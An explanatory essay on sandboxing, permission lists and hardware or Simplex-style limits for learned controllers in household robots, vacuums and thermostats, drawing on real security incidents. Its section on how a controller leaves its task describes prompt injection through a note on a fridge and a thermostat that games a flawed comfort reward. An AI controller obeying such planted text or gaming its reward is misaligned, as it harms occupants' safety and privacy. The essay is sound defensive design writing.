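# Permission Boundaries and Sandboxing for Learned Controllers in Household Robots and Appliances

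## What a learned controller is and what a permission boundary does

A learned controller is a trained model that chooses a device's actions or plans, so no written rule states what it will do. In specified software, the older alternative, engineers write down the intended behaviour and implement it in code that other people can read and analyse. Most household machines with a learned controller contain both. A robot vacuum, for example, may use a neural network to recognise a sock and ordinary code to stop its brush. A permission boundary is anything that restricts the learned part to the job the owner gave it, such as a missing network connection, a cap on motor force, a check on each action or a disposition acquired in training.

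Three devices cover most of the range of household robots and appliances. A robot vacuum drives at ankle height with a camera or a laser rangefinder and can do little damage, but it enters nearly every room. A learning thermostat learns when to heat the house from past settings and from when people come and go, and its only output switches a boiler or heat pump. A home robot with arms can open doors, pick up knives and carry hot things.

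### From the spoken command to the motor

Suppose the owner of a robot with arms asks it to put the mugs in the dishwasher. Microphones pick up the speech, cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints and hands report position and touch. NEO, a humanoid from 1X, has four microphones, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that its hands can sense touch and control the force they apply. The owner can also queue chores in a phone app, New Atlas reports.

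All of this arrives at the application processor, the device's main computer, which runs the operating system, the Wi-Fi connection and usually the neural networks. A planner, a language model that breaks a request into steps, might produce "open the dishwasher", "find a mug", "grasp it". A vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, then takes one step at a time and outputs target positions for the arm and fingers. The targets travel over an internal message bus to a microcontroller, a small chip near the motors that runs a short fixed program. The chip compares the target with the measured position many times a second and adjusts the current in the motor. As the arm moves, the cameras record the changed scene and the cycle repeats.

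The device connects to a cloud service, run on the manufacturer's servers, that holds the owner's account, delivers software updates and sometimes does part of the computing. NEO occasionally sends some sensor data to 1X's servers to finish a chore it is doing on its own, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (2026). The servers are not supposed to store the data.

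Timing is one reason for splitting the work between a large computer and a small chip. In January 2026, 1X presented a model that generates a short video of how the task should look, then converts it into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model takes twelve seconds to compute five seconds of motion. That is too slow to keep a robot upright or stop its hand from closing on someone's wrist. The fast loop near the motors handles such work, so it is a natural place for limits the large model cannot override.

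The other two devices have shorter chains. In a robot vacuum, the learned part often ends at recognition, and ordinary code plans the route. A thermostat's learned schedule works like a movement policy, but it outputs only a target temperature, which simple code uses to switch the heater on or off. In a robot with arms, learned components can appear at any of four points in the chain.

| Learned part | What goes in | What comes out | Household example |
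|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Images, sound | Labels and positions | A vacuum marks a cable as an obstacle |
| Movement policy | Joint and balance readings | Joint commands | A humanoid stays upright on a rug |
| VLA model | Images and an instruction | Joint commands | An arm grasps a mug |
| Planner | A request in words, often with images | Steps in words | "Clean my bedroom" becomes a list of chores |

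A controller's output affects how easily it can be checked. A person or a program can read "open the medicine cabinet" and reject it, but a VLA model outputs a stream of joint positions that doesn't name the cabinet. TechRadar quotes 1X describing its Redwood model as a "vision-language transformer" for "end-to-end" tasks such as fetching objects and opening doors. End-to-end generally means that no hand-coded stage sits between the camera image and the movement. Manufacturers also combine learned components. Xpeng's IRON humanoid uses three frameworks, including a VLA model, according to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* (2026). In some research, a general-purpose model drives the robot directly.

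### What is on sale in late 2026

Robot vacuums and learning thermostats have been ordinary retail goods for more than a decade. Vacuums with cameras use learning mostly to recognize objects, while thermostats use it to predict when people will be home and how the house will warm up.

Household robots with arms are only now arriving. 1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries planned to start in the United States in 2026 and in other markets from 2027. NEO weighs about 30 kg and can lift more than 68 kg, according to the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). A factory in California began production at the end of April 2026, and 1X employees had priority for the first units, which they tried at home. In the autumn the company was still taking refundable $200 deposits. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots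 into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) rightly treats the delivery dates as plans, not as evidence that households are using the robot.

Other robots cost less. Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, which PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) lists at $7,999 or $449 a month. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) reports that the robot folds laundry and tidies rooms, moves on wheels and has no fingers. In China, PrimeBOT began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots to buyers in seven cities on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). Its 10,000th unit left the production line in November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, but that figure doesn't measure how much housework the robots do.

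How much of a robot's behaviour is learned varies from hour to hour. 1X's product page, *NEO*, promises early owners "basic autonomy". For a chore the robot does not know, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee steers it remotely using a virtual-reality headset, and the session also provides training data. 1X blocks cooking entirely at the start. SMARTmania reports that in one early press trial a human operator controlled every movement, and the robot still nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. At Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, human operators steer the company's eight cleaning humanoids in real time with some help from AI, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* (2026). The same robot may therefore be run by a learned controller one hour and by a stranger the next, and a boundary that constrains only the model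 does not limit the stranger's access.

### Least privilege, the reference monitor and the sandbox

The vocabulary of permission boundaries comes from time-sharing computers, where many people used one machine and needed protection from one another. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for such machines. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do when it fails and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Under this principle, a thermostat would get access to the temperature and occupancy sensors, the heater switch and perhaps a weather forecast, but not to the doorbell camera, even if both devices share a cloud account.

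Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the designer starts with no access and adds permissions one at a time. Saltzer and Schroeder based their argument for it on the effects of mistakes. If the designer forgets a permission, the owner quickly notices that the device won't do something, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed for years because the device still works normally.

Least privilege depends on how the job is defined. A thermostat's manufacturer defines the job at the factory, but the owner of a NEO may define it by saying "empty the dishwasher" or, in another of New Atlas's examples, "organize the entryway". An entryway can contain coats, letters, car keys and the front door, so the minimum privileges for that request are hard to specify in advance and may include nearly all the privileges the robot has.

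A reference monitor is a check that every access must go through, that no program can alter, and that is small enough for people to verify. The idea became standard after a US Air Force planning study of 1972. Saltzer and Schroeder describe how such a check can work in hardware. A register holds two numbers, where a program's share of memory begins and how far it extends, and circuitry compares every memory reference with that range and refuses those outside it. The program cannot widen its own range, because the processor loads new numbers into the register only while a certain bit is on, and an ordinary program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor program at the same time.

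The household version could be a thermostat with a small chip between the learned schedule and the heater. The chip stores a lowest and a highest permitted temperature, every request for heat passes through it, and only a physical switch inside the case allows anyone to change the two limits. If the learned schedule could also turn on the heater through the owner's cloud account, the chip would no longer be a reference monitor, however well built, because those requests would bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement to check every request to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so the chip must also check requests during a software update.

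A sandbox is an enclosure that limits which files, networks, sensors and actuators a program can reach. A vacuum's recognition model can run in a sandbox that lets it receive camera frames and return labels but gives it no network connection or storage. The model may still mislabel an object, but it cannot upload the image. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, which lets a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. They pictured protection in general as a wall around each object, with a guard at a door in the wall. In those terms, the sandbox is the wall, the reference monitor is the guard, and least privilege is the rule for deciding who gets in.

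### Safe actions and authorised actions

Whether an action could cause injury or damage is a separate question from whether someone entitled to decide has allowed it. A vacuum that films a bedroom without permission causes no injury or damage. An owner who tells a robot to carry a pan of hot oil through a room where a toddler is playing has authorised something unsafe. A mechanism that checks for one of these problems may be useless for detecting the other.

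Saltzer and Schroeder call something unauthorised when it happens contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. They list three forms: releasing information, modifying it, and denying its use to someone entitled to it. Leaked bedroom footage is a release, an altered heating schedule is a modification, and a thermostat that locks out its owner is a denial of use. Their subject was stored information, so the definition has to be extended to cover an arm that opens the wrong drawer. Their warning that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system applies directly. A learned controller is always in that position, because it has valid access to the camera and the motors from the moment the device starts.

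Limits on how data may be used also have to hold after the data leaves the device, where the device's own permission boundary cannot enforce them. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 took photographs in testers' homes, which the company wanted for training its software. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of the pictures, including one of a woman on a toilet, ended up in closed groups on social media. SMARTmania notes that the testers had agreed to the collection, and both iRobot and the labelling firm called the sharing a breach of contract. Because these were test units with consenting users, the case is not evidence that vacuums sold in shops film in secret. The device was permitted to take and send the pictures, and the violation occurred when people later shared them. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over information after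 its release "putting strings on information" and found the mechanisms for it rare and incomplete.

TecnoAndroid reports that Tau's cleaning service is free to customers who accept that its robots record every visit in full, that nobody can switch off the cameras, and that the company keeps the footage indefinitely to train its models. These robots film far more than the vacuum in the bedroom did. The person who booked the visit has authorised all of this filming, but a guest or child who walks into view has not.

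1X has built several of NEO's controls around authorisation. An operator can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled and after the owner admits them by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected. The owner can also declare rooms off limits, but this control is blunt because a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it.

### How a controller leaves its task

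The most common way is error. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported that robots running its Helix 2.5 model had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never entered before. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. A comparable model without pretraining on Figure's data about human behaviour completed 9%, according to Market Business News. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures are the company's own, without independent peer review, and that the robot is not on consumer sale. Some failures may also be unfinished chores, such as a half-folded towel, in which the robot crossed no boundary. The results show that errors are still common in unfamiliar homes, but not how often an error takes the robot into the wrong room or drawer.

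Someone can also manipulate a controller into leaving its task. The typical method against language-driven systems is prompt injection, in which a model treats text, speech or an image in its surroundings as an instruction. A planner that can read the label on a medicine bottle can also read a note that a visitor has left on the fridge, through the same camera. A low average error rate is little reassurance against such attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare input that works.

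A controller can also cause problems by doing exactly what its training rewarded, if the reward was wrong. For example, a thermostat's developers might score comfort by how seldom anyone touches the dial. If residents who feel too warm open a window instead of turning the dial down, the thermostat might learn to overheat the house without any malfunction or outside interference. The fault is likely to recur in every unit that runs the same model, and it would pass a test that used the same score.

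A boundary has to handle all of this, and it is hard to prove that one does. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that preventing every unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so the proof must show that the designer anticipated every possible threat. Engineers and researchers disagree about where to put the main effort. Some favour platform permissions, where the operating system, network, message bus and cloud account block the controller's access to everything its job does not require. Some favour motion limits, which are bounds on speed, force, position and temperature enforced by a part independent of the learned controller. Others want a task gate, a check outside the controller that admits an action only if it fits the authorised task or a stated safety policy. Still others favour trained restraint, which means training the controller itself to refuse, hold still or stay within its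 task.

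## The case for limiting what the device can reach

Security engineers who have to run a stranger's program usually assume it is harmful, because they cannot read it closely enough to be sure it isn't. They decide which files, connections and devices it may use, and the operating system blocks access to the rest. Web browsers already work this way. Any page can carry code from anyone, so Chrome confines that code to processes that cannot open the user's documents. Advocates of platform permissions want to treat a learned controller as untrusted code too, even though it comes from the manufacturer.

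The great advantage of limiting what the device can reach is that nobody has to understand the model. Suppose the permissions let a fixed set of commands through to the motors, the storage and the network, and block all others. Whatever the model has learned, it can then act only through sequences of those commands, even after a mistake, a prompt injection or training on a badly chosen reward. An engineer can list the commands and work out the worst outcome, and the answer still holds after the manufacturer retrains the model. The code that blocks commands is specified software, so other engineers can read and test it.

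However, the permissions apply to single commands, and a device can do harm through a series of permitted commands. If a controller may choose among ten commands, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty commands, and a permission system allows all of them. For example, a series of wheel turns can take a vacuum to the top of the stairs even though no single turn is dangerous.

The set must also include whatever other programs will do at the controller's request. A recognition model with no network connection can still leak pictures if it can save a file in a folder that the diagnostics program uploads every night. Security engineers call the diagnostics program here a confused deputy, because it uses its own network access on behalf of a program that has none.

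### The layers, from the process to the cloud

A running program, or process, can act outside its own memory only by making requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has included a filter for these calls, seccomp, since 2005. Once a process enters seccomp's original mode, it cannot leave, and it can only read from and write to channels that are already open, finish handling an interruption, and exit. If it tries anything else, the kernel can kill it. A later version lets developers write their own list of permitted calls, and Android has used one since version 8.

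Developers could build the recognition model's sandbox this way, with one open channel for camera frames and another for labels. In practice, a neural network also needs memory and, usually, access to the driver for the chip that speeds it up. These drivers are large programs with their own flaws, so allowing access to one can weaken the sandbox considerably. The kernel can check which call the process makes and on which channel, but not whether the outgoing label is right.

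The programs on a robot exchange messages over a bus, and permissions can apply there too. Much of robotics uses ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is a set of libraries. Each program, or node, publishes messages on named topics, and other nodes subscribe to them. Wheel commands usually travel on a topic called cmd_vel. The ROS 2 security tools can give a program a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may publish or subscribe to. These lists can let the route planner send wheel commands while blocking the music player from doing so. Developers have to turn these tools on; otherwise, any program that can join the bus can drive the robot. Even with the tools on, the bus checks only whether the sender has permission, so it would still deliver a command from the route planner that steers the robot into an obstacle.

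A home router can limit which outside servers a device talks to. RFC 8520, an internet specification from 2019, lets the manufacturer supply the list. The device announces a web address when it joins the network, software on the home network fetches a signed file from that address, and the router turns the file into traffic rules. A thermostat's file might allow only the manufacturer's server and a clock service. The scheme requires a router that supports it, and it suits devices with a few fixed uses. A home robot that looks up recipes and appliance manuals would need a much longer list. The router can read addresses and port numbers but not the contents of an encrypted connection, so it would not block pictures of a bedroom sent to an allowed server, such as the manufacturer's own.

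Smart-home devices from different makers increasingly communicate through Matter, a standard backed by Apple, Google and Amazon, among others. Every Matter device keeps an access-control list. Each entry names a client, its level of access (view, operate, manage or administer) and the part of the device it can access. The device rejects any request that no entry covers. An owner could let a home robot operate the dishwasher but leave it off the front door lock's list. But permission to operate a thermostat covers every temperature the thermostat accepts, at any hour, and the list doesn't take into account the reason for a request.

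The last layer is the manufacturer's cloud. Many connected devices use MQTT, a lightweight protocol in which a central server, the broker, passes messages between devices and apps, again on topics. Each vacuum should have its own certificate, and a policy on the server should limit that certificate to certain topics, ideally only those containing the vacuum's own serial number. The broker can then stop one vacuum from reading another's messages. But it can't distinguish the owner tapping "start" in the app from someone else using the owner's phone.

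### A permission list for a robot vacuum

A vacuum might rely on learning more than most do, using one model both to recognise objects and to choose the route. Under least privilege, its list of permissions might look like this.

| Resource | What the controller may do | What the platform refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, rangefinder, bump sensors | Read them during a cleaning job | Reading them in the dock |
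| Microphone | Nothing | All access |
| Wheels, brush, suction | Send speed commands | Changing the motor chip's program |
| Loudspeaker | Request one of a few stored sounds | Playing any other audio |
| Map of the home | Read and update it | Opening other files, including the Wi-Fi password |
| Internet | Hand one of eight status codes to another program, once a minute | Opening a connection, sending images or text |
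| Other devices in the home | Nothing | All access |
| Software updates | Nothing | Installing or altering software |

If an adversary subverted the controller and picked every command, the robot still could not listen to a conversation, unlock the door or reach the neighbour's vacuum. But it could drive anywhere its wheels can take it. It could park behind a bedroom door, spread a pet's mess through the flat, swallow a phone cable or skip the kitchen and report the job as done. Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of a report by The Verge, describes how hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 to chase pets and shout racist slurs. The loudspeaker rule would have prevented the slurs, but it would not have protected the pets, because chasing a dog takes the same wheel commands as cleaning a floor.

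Limiting a cleaning robot to sending one of eight status codes a minute slows any leak. Each code carries three bits, so the robot can send 180 bits an hour. At that rate, a small photograph of 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits, would take over 2,200 hours of cleaning to send, which is about six years at an hour a day. But whether anybody is at home is a single bit, so the first code can reveal it to anyone who can read the status messages and knows what to look for.

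The map can leak much more data. If the owner's app shows the map, a separate mapping program has to send it, and a subverted controller can hide data in it by drawing walls that do not exist. A map of 500 by 500 squares, each marked free or blocked, holds 250,000 bits, more than half of that photograph in one upload. The mapping program would be a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its permissions for another program that lacks them. The designer could send the map only over the home network, though the owner could then not view it from the office, or could have separate code draw the map from the rangefinder alone. An engineer can find this flaw and choose between the remedies without knowing what the model has learned.

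### How permissions fail in practice

The argument so far assumes that a device's permissions are the ones somebody intended. In 2016 Fernandes, Jung and Prakash tested that assumption in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, a study of Samsung's SmartThings, then a leading platform for smart-home apps. They analysed the code of 499 apps and found that more than half had more access than they needed, because the units of permission were too coarse. An app that only needed to lock a door at night could also unlock it. The researchers then built attacks that planted a new code in a door lock and set off a false fire alarm. Samsung has since replaced that platform, but the problem can return wherever a permission covers a whole device and the job needs only one of its functions.

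A missing permission check can do more damage than a coarse one. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to write an app for steering his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He extracted the token that proved the vacuum was his and connected to DJI's servers. Popular Science reports that the same credentials gave him access to the camera feeds, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to the MQTT broker, which had no permissions for individual topics, so any logged-in client could read every device's messages. DJI had encrypted the connection between vacuum and server, but that only protected against eavesdroppers on the connection, and Azdoufal had logged in as a legitimate client.

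The evidence of access is stronger for the maps than for the cameras. On 10 February a reporter from The Verge watched Azdoufal's laptop list 6,700 devices in nine minutes. Given only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, the laptop retrieved the vacuum's battery level, the room it was cleaning and an accurate floor plan. By then DJI had blocked outsiders from driving the vacuums or viewing their cameras, so the reporter saw live video only from Azdoufal's own vacuum. DJI conceded a "theoretical potential" for access to live video and said that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

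DJI began repairs on 8 February, two days before the demonstration, but the first patch did not reach all the servers. Half an hour before thousands of vacuums reported in, the company told The Verge that it had resolved the problem. A second update, on 10 February, reached the remaining servers. A week later, according to DroneXL, at least one other flaw that Azdoufal had found was still open. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that updates have since fully resolved the server fault and that the company found no evidence of misuse. It also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds, including one to the European consumer standard ETSI EN 303 645. The Romo was supposed to keep its room maps on the device, not in the cloud, yet floor plans still passed through the open broker.

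Shark vacuums were more broadly exposed, although the broker did check certificates against a policy. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and extracted its certificate for Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the manufacturer, SharkNinja, had never restricted the certificate to the vacuum that carried it. Anyone holding the certificate could therefore send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region (a group of data centres serving one part of the world), which ran them with full privileges. The researcher took control of a second vacuum he had bought, a different model, and watched through its camera.

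He then monitored one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of those devices, 673,816 (44%) responded in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. These figures measure the certificate's reach, not the number of vacuums taken over. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that attackers had used the flaw against customers.

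In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security firm Finite State, describes the fault as a confusion of authentication with authorisation. The cloud service correctly identified each vacuum but did not check what that vacuum was permitted to do. Developers can easily make this mistake when they are trying to get a device working. *Uploading a Certificate to Amazon AWS Cloud*, a setup guide from the chip maker Microchip, has them create a policy that "allows all the connected devices to perform all actions". Such a policy may be fine on a workbench, but a product that ships with it still works as expected, so its owners have no reason to complain. There is no evidence that SharkNinja started from such a template.

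SharkNinja fixed the problem on 20 July 2026 by narrowing the policy in its own cloud account, a simple change that required no new software for the vacuums. The fix came a week after tokay0 published his findings and 141 days after he first reported them.

Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged robots, made a similar mistake with machines that can do more harm. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid, from Bluetooth range without a password. One weakness was a Unitree cloud service that gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, documents another route, in which the robot accepted control messages for its internal bus from the local network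 without a login. The bus uses DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 normally runs on, and signed topic permissions exist for DDS.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026. Firmware released on 1 September reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. Using two G1 robots in a room, he showed that one could pass the attack to the other. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that, a year earlier, other researchers had disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models, two of them robot dogs, that also let an attack spread between robots. Robots of the same make share software, so a permission check missing from one is usually missing from the others.

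Updates need particular scrutiny because anyone who can replace a device's software can rewrite its permission list. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that outsiders can alter Unitree's update packages and that the robots will still accept them. The weakness appeared to affect every model the company offered in February 2026, though at that time nobody had published a way to get an altered package into the update process. Ecovacs vacuums and their base stations had a related weakness, because they downloaded code without checking its integrity. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists the affected versions, and later ones contain the fix. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that a reference monitor keep checking during maintenance applies to these updates.

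The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of security flaws in December 2026. Of its 255 records on robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. The database includes only flaws that somebody looked for and published, so it cannot show what share of robots is vulnerable. The figures on repairs are more informative. Just under half of the robot records (127) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records on AI software.

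### What these failures imply for learned controllers

All of these were faults in specified software. Neither the Romo's fault nor the Shark's came from anything a neural network had learned, and the same faults could have occurred in a vacuum that steered by bouncing off walls. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the Romo case as the malfunction of an AI system. That is misleading if it suggests that better training would have helped, because a vacuum that followed every command correctly would still have sent its floor plan to the same open broker.

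The failures can count for or against platform permissions. People could find each fault by examining code or server behaviour, describe it in a sentence and repair it for a whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with a fault spread across millions of numerical weights. But the manufacturers had written permissions, or believed they had, and the devices worked normally while those permissions were wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted that forgotten prohibitions would go unnoticed in this way. An engineer who calculates the worst case from the intended permissions will get the wrong answer. In the Shark case, that answer would have been one vacuum, when the actual permissions exposed a region full of them.

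Overlapping layers reduce this risk. On a Shark vacuum, a learned controller that could read the certificate could have reached everything the faulty cloud policy allowed. A process filter that blocked the controller from stored keys and the network would have contained it despite that policy. Likewise, a properly narrow cloud policy limits the damage when somebody breaks the filter. The layers need different authors, or at least different code, because otherwise a single missing ownership check can undo several of them.

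The most thorough way to apply least privilege is to omit the network connection. Failures in manufacturers' clouds have increased interest in vacuums that work entirely offline, according to Tom's Hardware. A misconfigured server cannot expose such a vacuum's floor plan to strangers. However, the owner cannot start the vacuum from work unless the home network allows remote access, and the manufacturer cannot fix it remotely. This trade-off seems reasonable for a vacuum, but it is harder to justify for a robot that needs the manufacturer's computers to plan its movements.

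None of these incidents tested a permission list against a misbehaving model. The case for permission lists rests on the argument that they limit what a controller can do however its model behaves, and on long experience with restricting other untrusted code. Both are good reasons to keep a vacuum's controller off the network, but they are weaker when the danger comes from a movement the list must allow.

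### When the robot has hands

Finnicum and King discussed permissions for robot apps in 2011, in *Building Secure Robot Applications*, when phone app stores were still new. Phone permissions are a useful but limited model for robots. An owner who lets a map app use a phone's location sensor grants access to a recognisable kind of information. But letting a laundry app use a robot's arm would allow it to open a handbag as well as fold a shirt.

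Arms also let a robot bypass the permissions on other devices. If the owner leaves the robot off the front door lock's Matter access list, the lock rejects its messages, but the robot can still go to the door and turn the latch by hand. It can also turn the oven's knob, press the thermostat's buttons, and type on an unlocked laptop left on the kitchen table. Houses have few access controls against someone already inside, because until now the people inside were mostly those the owner had let in.

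The platform can still enforce some limits. It can keep recordings in the house, stop the robot from ordering goods in the owner's name and prevent it from sending commands to other robots. It can also cut power to the arms unless a job is under way, which at least stops the robot from opening the front door while idle. For finer control, the designers would have to write permissions about objects and places, such as "may touch crockery" or "may not open the medicine cabinet". But the operating system handles files, channels and topics, and it represents the cabinet only as pixels and joint angles. Another program would have to recognise the cabinet first, and if that program is also a learned model, the permission depends on the same kind of software it was meant to restrain.

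## The case for independent limits on motion, force and heat

A chip beside a motor can limit how hard an arm pushes on a cabinet door without recognising the cabinet. It measures the motor's current, speed and temperature, and cuts the power when one of them passes a fixed value. Control engineers like to start with limits on such quantities. They let the learned controller output any command, but a small part that they can verify can override it to limit speed, force, position and heat.

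In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, of Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, describes this as a division of authority. Ando would treat a VLA model's output as "a proposal, not a command". A nearby computer approves, changes or rejects the proposal, and controllers inside the robot keep the final authority to stop. Ando argues for this design but reports no test of it.

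Physical limits also constrain harmful sequences of commands that platform permissions allow. A speed limit applies to the machine's motion after every command, so it holds for any sequence, even one nobody anticipated.

### Limits that need no software

The most dependable limit is a motor too weak to do harm, because no software fault can make it push harder. A joint that can produce at most 6 newton-metres of torque (an invented figure, like the others in these examples) can push with at most 6/0.3 = 20 newtons at the end of a 30 cm forearm, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

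A moving body also carries kinetic energy, ½mv². A 4 kg vacuum at 0.3 m/s carries 0.18 joules. A 30 kg humanoid, about the weight of NEO, carries 15 joules at 1 m/s. If it topples and its centre of mass drops 80 cm, it lands with about 235 joules. Low mass therefore protects people even when every other limit has failed. But weak motors and light bodies make a robot less useful. NEO can lift more than twice its own weight, so it needs some other limit on force.

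Designers can limit heat with a thermal fuse, a link in the power line that melts at a set temperature and breaks the circuit permanently. A fuse beside the heater that dries a vacuum's mop works even if the chip, the software and the temperature sensor have all failed. It has to sit where the heat builds up, because it responds only to its own temperature.

Designers can also wire bumper and cliff switches straight to the motor driver, the circuit that feeds current to the wheels. If the switches are connected only to the main processor, a software crash can leave the wheels turning and the switch signals unread. The direct connection should block only forward motion, so that a vacuum that touches a table leg can still back away.

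### Whether the vacuum stops in time

A switch can work perfectly and still act too late. Suppose a vacuum drives at v = 0.3 m/s, its cliff sensor detects the edge of a stair d = 4 cm ahead, the brakes respond after a delay of t = 50 ms, and the wheels then slow it at a = 1 m/s². It travels

vt + v²/2a = 0.015 + 0.045 = 0.06 m

before it stops. That is 6 cm, so it falls. Setting the stopping distance equal to d and solving for the speed gives

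v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad) = −0.05 + √0.0825 ≈ 0.237 m/s.

The safe speed is about 0.24 m/s, but the designer should round down to 0.23, because at exactly 0.24 the vacuum needs 4.08 cm.

The speed cap depends on the assumed braking, delay and sensor range. If dust on a tiled floor halves the braking, the safe speed falls to about 0.18 m/s, and if the delay doubles to 100 ms, it falls to 0.20 m/s. The designer therefore has to calculate the cap from the longest delay that can occur and the slipperiest floor the vacuum will meet, and the sensor has to detect the edge at 4 cm from every angle of approach. Alternatively, the vacuum could keep its speed of 0.3 m/s if the sensor detected the edge at 6 cm or the brakes slowed it at 1.8 m/s².

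### A trusted backup that takes over

A fixed cap of 0.23 m/s slows the vacuum everywhere, even in the middle of the living room. The Simplex architecture avoids this by adding a simple backup controller and a decision module that switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

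Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not change any item, then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. With a physical machine, it may be impossible to check whether a command is correct, but a monitor can check whether the backup controller could still recover after the machine carries it out. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, using control laws from the older 747, can handle.

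*Recoverable* has an exact meaning here. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of safe states that the machine never leaves once the backup is in control. Suppose the vacuum has a depth camera that sees a stair half a metre away, and its backup simply brakes. At distance d from the edge, the vacuum is recoverable while d ≥ vt + v²/2a. If the decision module checks every T = 20 ms, the vacuum can move another vT closer between checks, so the learned controller stays in charge only while

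d − vT ≥ vt + v²/2a.

For a vacuum with a top speed of 0.3 m/s, the backup takes control 6.6 cm from the edge, and elsewhere the vacuum can clean at full speed. The module must also decide when to hand control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum wait so that the backup can stabilise the robot first.

The design's strength is that the calculation includes nothing about the learned controller. It assumes that engineers know how the machine behaves under the backup, that the sensors report distance and speed correctly, and that the delay never exceeds t. The backup must also suit the machine. Braking works for a robot vacuum, but not for a humanoid in mid-stride. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling them and pulling up.

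The backup and the decision module also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if both execute in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops them removes the protection. If a home robot runs them on its application processor, next to the neural networks, its limit is not independent in practice. Sha suggests building the trusted part into the circuits of a programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it. Bak (2009) also designed the hardware and software together in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*.

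*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to a learned controller on a real wheeled robot. The learned controller imitated example drives along a path, and the backup was a conventional path-following program. The robot reportedly stayed safe even when the researchers injected faults. Choosing between the two controllers took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period, so a household processor could probably keep up. The analysis beforehand is more demanding, because if engineers underestimate the range of states from which the backup can recover, the backup takes over too early and the learned controller is of little use.

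### The thermostat's two temperatures

A learning thermostat can use the same design with almost no computation. For example, a chip between the learned schedule and the heater could turn the heating on below 7 °C, to keep the pipes from freezing, turn it off above 26 °C, and otherwise pass on the schedule's commands. If the heating is a heat pump, a timer can also keep it off for a few minutes between starts, because rapid switching wears out the compressor.

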